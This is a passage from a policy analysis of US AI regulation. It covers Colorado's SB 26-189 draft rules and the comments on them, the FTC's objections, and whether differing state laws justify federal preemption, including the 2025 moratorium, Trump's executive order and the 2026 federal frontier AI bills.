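The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by January 1, 2027, and the October 2026 draft drew complaints from both sides. Business groups from technology, banking and other industries objected to the tight timetable and possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations (*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

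Crenshaw also complained, fairly, that the state had published no quantitative analysis of what the rules would cost businesses. The law budgets $46,190 for the state to carry it out in the first year, enough for less than half of one employee's time. That amount suggests the legislature wasn't expecting a large enforcement campaign, but it doesn't indicate what companies will spend.

Crenshaw also has a narrower objection to a presumption in the draft rules. If a reviewer looks at the program's output about an applicant and reaches the same result, the state will presume that the program materially influenced the decision. Crenshaw argues that this penalizes careful reviewers who happen to agree with an accurate tool. An employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. That protects careful employers, but they will have to keep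 evidence of their reviews, which also costs money.

Crenshaw also objects that the draft would make employers name the source of each piece of personal data, including sources further up a vendor's supply chain. It helps the state's case that the law requires employers to disclose "sources" as well as categories. But the law requires this only to the extent that the developer has given the employer the necessary information, so he has the better argument about sources the employer doesn't know about.

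EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay welcomed the draft as a step forward but warned that companies using these tools could exploit some provisions to avoid responsibility.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, objects to the law itself. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) warns that a company may deceive consumers if it steers a system's output to comply with a state law such as Colorado's. The software firm, for example, might advertise the most accurate ranking it can produce and then quietly adjust the scores so that men and women do equally well. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* explains that, in the FTC's view, complying with Colorado law would be no defense. Arnold & Porter adds that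 the agency thinks the revised act has many of the same problems as the original and that federal law may preempt it.

The FTC's argument is weaker against SB 26-189 than against the 2024 act. The new law has no separate duty to prevent unequal results, and its liability provisions apply discrimination laws that Colorado already had. Naming developers as possible defendants may add some pressure to adjust scores, but most of that pressure would exist anyway. The FTC also accepts that a company may be able to avoid deception by being truthful about what its model aims to do.

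As of early December 2026, SB 26-189 is still due to take effect on January 1, but the April court order delays its enforcement. The court's docket showed no injunction request from xAI as of mid-November, and the company has 28 days after the attorney general adopts the final rules to file one. If the attorney general adopts them on the last permitted day, xAI will have until January 29. The attorney general cannot act on violations until two weeks after the court rules on that request. This delay gives companies some of the extra time that Crenshaw asked for.

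## Whether differing state laws justify a single federal rule

Luna complained about the combined effect of all the states' rules, whereas Crenshaw's request for more time concerned only one state's. Congress has passed no general AI law, so the states write their own, and those laws differ. A company that sells nationally has to comply with every one that applies to it, which raises its costs and leaves less money for new products. A single federal law that replaced the state laws would remove the duplication.

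In the *Primer*, American Action Forum analyst Luna comes closest to arguing that differing state laws justify a single federal rule, warning that a decentralized approach risks "inconsistencies and ambiguities that harm the industry". She also credits the states with addressing regional needs, and in both texts she treats preemption as a choice for Trump and Congress.

AAF doesn't appear to have taken a firmer position since. Its compendium criticizes fragmentation but proposes nothing to Congress. By contrast, Americans for Prosperity (2026), a conservative advocacy group, and its coalition partners asked Congress for temporary preemption, arguing that it would help startups compete and attract investment.

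### What the bill counts measure

In the *Primer*, Luna uses a National Conference of State Legislatures tracker to report that states introduced more than 500 AI bills over two years and enacted more than 60, or about 12 percent. She says a significant portion of the enacted bills dealt with the government's use of AI. Others dealt with AI literacy or funded studies of AI in schools. A law on how a state agency supervises its software costs a private company nothing unless the company sells to that agency.

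Luna's figures also show that Maryland and Utah had enacted the most AI bills, but she rightly ignored the count when she chose California and Colorado as examples of costly state laws.

The numbers have since grown considerably. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, counted more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, of which only a small fraction would have imposed broad mandates on developers. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* puts the number of enacted laws in the hundreds but adds that most have little substance or place no mandates on developers or deployers. It also says that legislators get more serious about substantive AI rules every session, so the small share of demanding laws may grow.

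A bill that fails can still cost companies money, because cautious ones pay lawyers to track it and perhaps lobbyists to oppose it. That expense is small compared with the cost of annual audits, for example, and a large company can bear it more easily than a startup.

### When one state's law binds companies everywhere

One strict state law can matter more than 60 mild ones, because few AI companies would give up California's customers to avoid a rule. Whether the rule spreads to other states depends on what it regulates.

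If California requires safety tests before a model's release, the developer has to test the whole model, wherever it will be used. Similarly, once a summary of training data is published on a website, readers in other states can see it. But an employer can send a notice to job applicants in Denver without sending one to applicants in Dallas. Luna's phrase about costs for "companies nationwide" therefore fits California's laws on AI models much better than it fits most of Colorado's duties on employers.

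The cost of complying with several state laws also depends on how much they overlap. Suppose three states each require a safety report, and the reports would cost a company $1 million, $2 million and $3 million. If the most expensive report contains everything in the other two, the company writes only that one and spends $3 million. If the three have nothing in common, it spends $6 million. A federal law that replaced all three with the $3 million report would save the company nothing in the first case and $3 million in the second. A weaker federal law would save money in both cases, but in the first case the saving would come entirely from weaker rules rather than uniformity.

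People who argue about the patchwork of state laws often treat those two kinds of saving as one. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, contends that the largest technology companies want a more permissive legal environment as well as regulatory clarity. That is an opponent's account of their motives, but the arithmetic shows why it is hard for outsiders to tell the two apart.

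### Frontier laws are growing alike, and laws on automated decisions less so

The patchwork argument is weakest for frontier models. California has SB 53, New York has the RAISE Act, and Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in 2026. All three deal with catastrophic risks from the most capable models. They are similar enough that the drafters of a federal bill could borrow heavily from all of them, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

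The state laws aren't identical. DLA Piper notes that only the Illinois law requires third-party audits. But an audit for Illinois doesn't stop a developer from complying in California or New York, so this is close to the first case in the example above, where the strictest state sets most of the cost and the others add some paperwork. These laws also give little support to the idea that states should fit rules to local needs, since an AI-assisted cyberattack on a power grid is much the same problem in Illinois as in California.

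The similarity could end, because another state could pass a law like SB 1047, with its shutdown requirement and large penalties. For a frontier developer, preemption may be more useful as protection against future laws than as relief from current ones.

Rules on automated decisions differ more. Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025) includes New York City's audits of hiring tools among its examples. Colorado, by contrast, has replaced its yearly impact assessments with notices, explanations and human review. If the 30-person software firm has one customer hiring in Denver and another in New York, it has to pay for both the New York audit and the Colorado explanations, since neither can replace the other. These costs add up, and they fall on small companies as well as large ones. Center Forward (2026), a policy group, reports that some in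 industry fear the patchwork will produce "inoperable compliance structures". That seems too strong for these two sets of rules, since a company can follow both.

The case for letting states experiment is also stronger than the case for a single federal rule. Colorado replaced its demanding 2024 law before anyone had to comply. Congress might have taken much longer to correct the same mistake, which would have applied to the whole country.

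### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget package. This was Washington's first serious attempt to end the patchwork of state laws, but it would not have created a federal rule. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*, a five-year compromise in the Senate failed to win enough backing, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the provision. The case for replacing fifty rules with one gives little support to such a plan, because a moratorium alone would have left many uses of AI with no specific rule.

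Observers disagree about what the vote meant. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls it a clear rejection of the moratorium. The Center for American Progress, which opposes preemption, warned other opponents not to read too much into the margin. It argued that the proposal failed because of how its drafters had shaped it to fit reconciliation, the special procedure for budget bills, and not because nearly every senator opposed a ban on state AI laws.

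Later events partly support both views. Senator Ted Cruz promised to bring the idea back, and by November 2025 Republicans were again circulating language to block enforcement of state AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. So the 99 to 1 vote overstated the opposition. But Congress failed to pass that version too, which suggests a moratorium without federal standards lacked the votes under either procedure.

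Trump had declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", as quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group. He then acted without Congress, making the patchwork argument in an executive order he signed on December 11, 2025. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) summarizes the order's reasoning as a concern that differing state laws could burden companies and harm the innovation that global AI leadership requires.

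The order relies on pressure through three tools described by the law firm ZwillGen (2025): Justice Department lawsuits against state laws, conditions on federal funding, and claims by federal agencies that their authority displaces state rules. Trump also told the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered onerous, and exempted child safety protections from the preemption effort. MultiState notes that he singled out Colorado's 2024 act. The Justice Department later joined xAI's lawsuit, which is consistent with this approach.

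An executive order cannot repeal a state law. ZwillGen advised its readers that state AI laws would stay enforceable unless a court or Congress acted. EPIC takes the same view and has contested every federal preemption move since Trump's order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order doesn't seem to have deterred many legislators. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were regulating AI more and more six months after he signed it.

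### The federal bills of 2026

The defeat of the moratorium changed the debate. The Foundation for American Innovation, which had criticized SB 1047 as vague, wrote in *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) that a consensus had emerged against preemption without a national framework. The White House published its outline of such a framework in March 2026. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, the administration wanted a larger federal role in setting baseline policy but would let states keep their generally applicable laws and control their own use of AI.

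In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft would have turned the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois into national standards, including third-party audits. It would have displaced California's law on training-data summaries and part of its watermarking law, but preserved state laws on the deployment and use of AI, along with general civil rights and product liability law.

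The draft would therefore have dealt with the California laws that best fit Luna's complaint but left most of Colorado's duties on employers and lenders in place. It would have unified the frontier laws, which were already similar, but not the laws on automated decisions, which can give a company quite different duties in different places.

Even for frontier developers, the savings might have been modest. A company already paying for audits in Illinois would still have needed them. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal standard, so a developer might have faced many enforcers who interpreted it differently. The preemption would also have expired after three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The expiration was meant to make Congress revisit the question, but a company planning five years ahead could not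 have counted on a single rule.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits or incident reports. States could still have regulated deployers and users. Trahan's office said that because of this change, Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft, now supported the bill. In a statement released by the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, another supporter, made the familiar argument for uniform standards instead of a fifty-state patchwork.

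The bill's main safety duties applied only to developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had revenue above $50 million. That weakens the claim that differing state laws on frontier safety slow innovation. If, for illustration, complying with several such laws cost one of these companies $5 million a year, that would be at most 1.5 percent of its average annual development spending.

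Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill would have displaced state laws immediately, while the private market for overseeing companies' safety work would have taken years to set up. In the meantime, developers would have been free of some state duties without a working federal replacement. Congress could fix this fairly easily by delaying preemption until the new system is ready.

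By December 2026 the leading proposals had moved away from preemption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none would override stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan has said they are still talking.

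These bills set a floor, so a developer would have to meet the federal standard everywhere and any stricter state standard as well. A company that already complies in California and Illinois would have one more set of rules to follow. The federal law might still discourage other states from writing their own rules if legislators there thought the federal standard was good enough. Preemption has other backers in Congress, though. The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has outlined a proposal that would displace state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

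Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced, and Democrats will then control both houses. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections but thinks the elections could bring a federal standard. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that any such law must get past a president who prefers light regulation. Trump has asked for one national standard that burdens companies as little as possible. A strict federal law that left even stricter state laws in place would not meet either request, and if he vetoed it, Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him.
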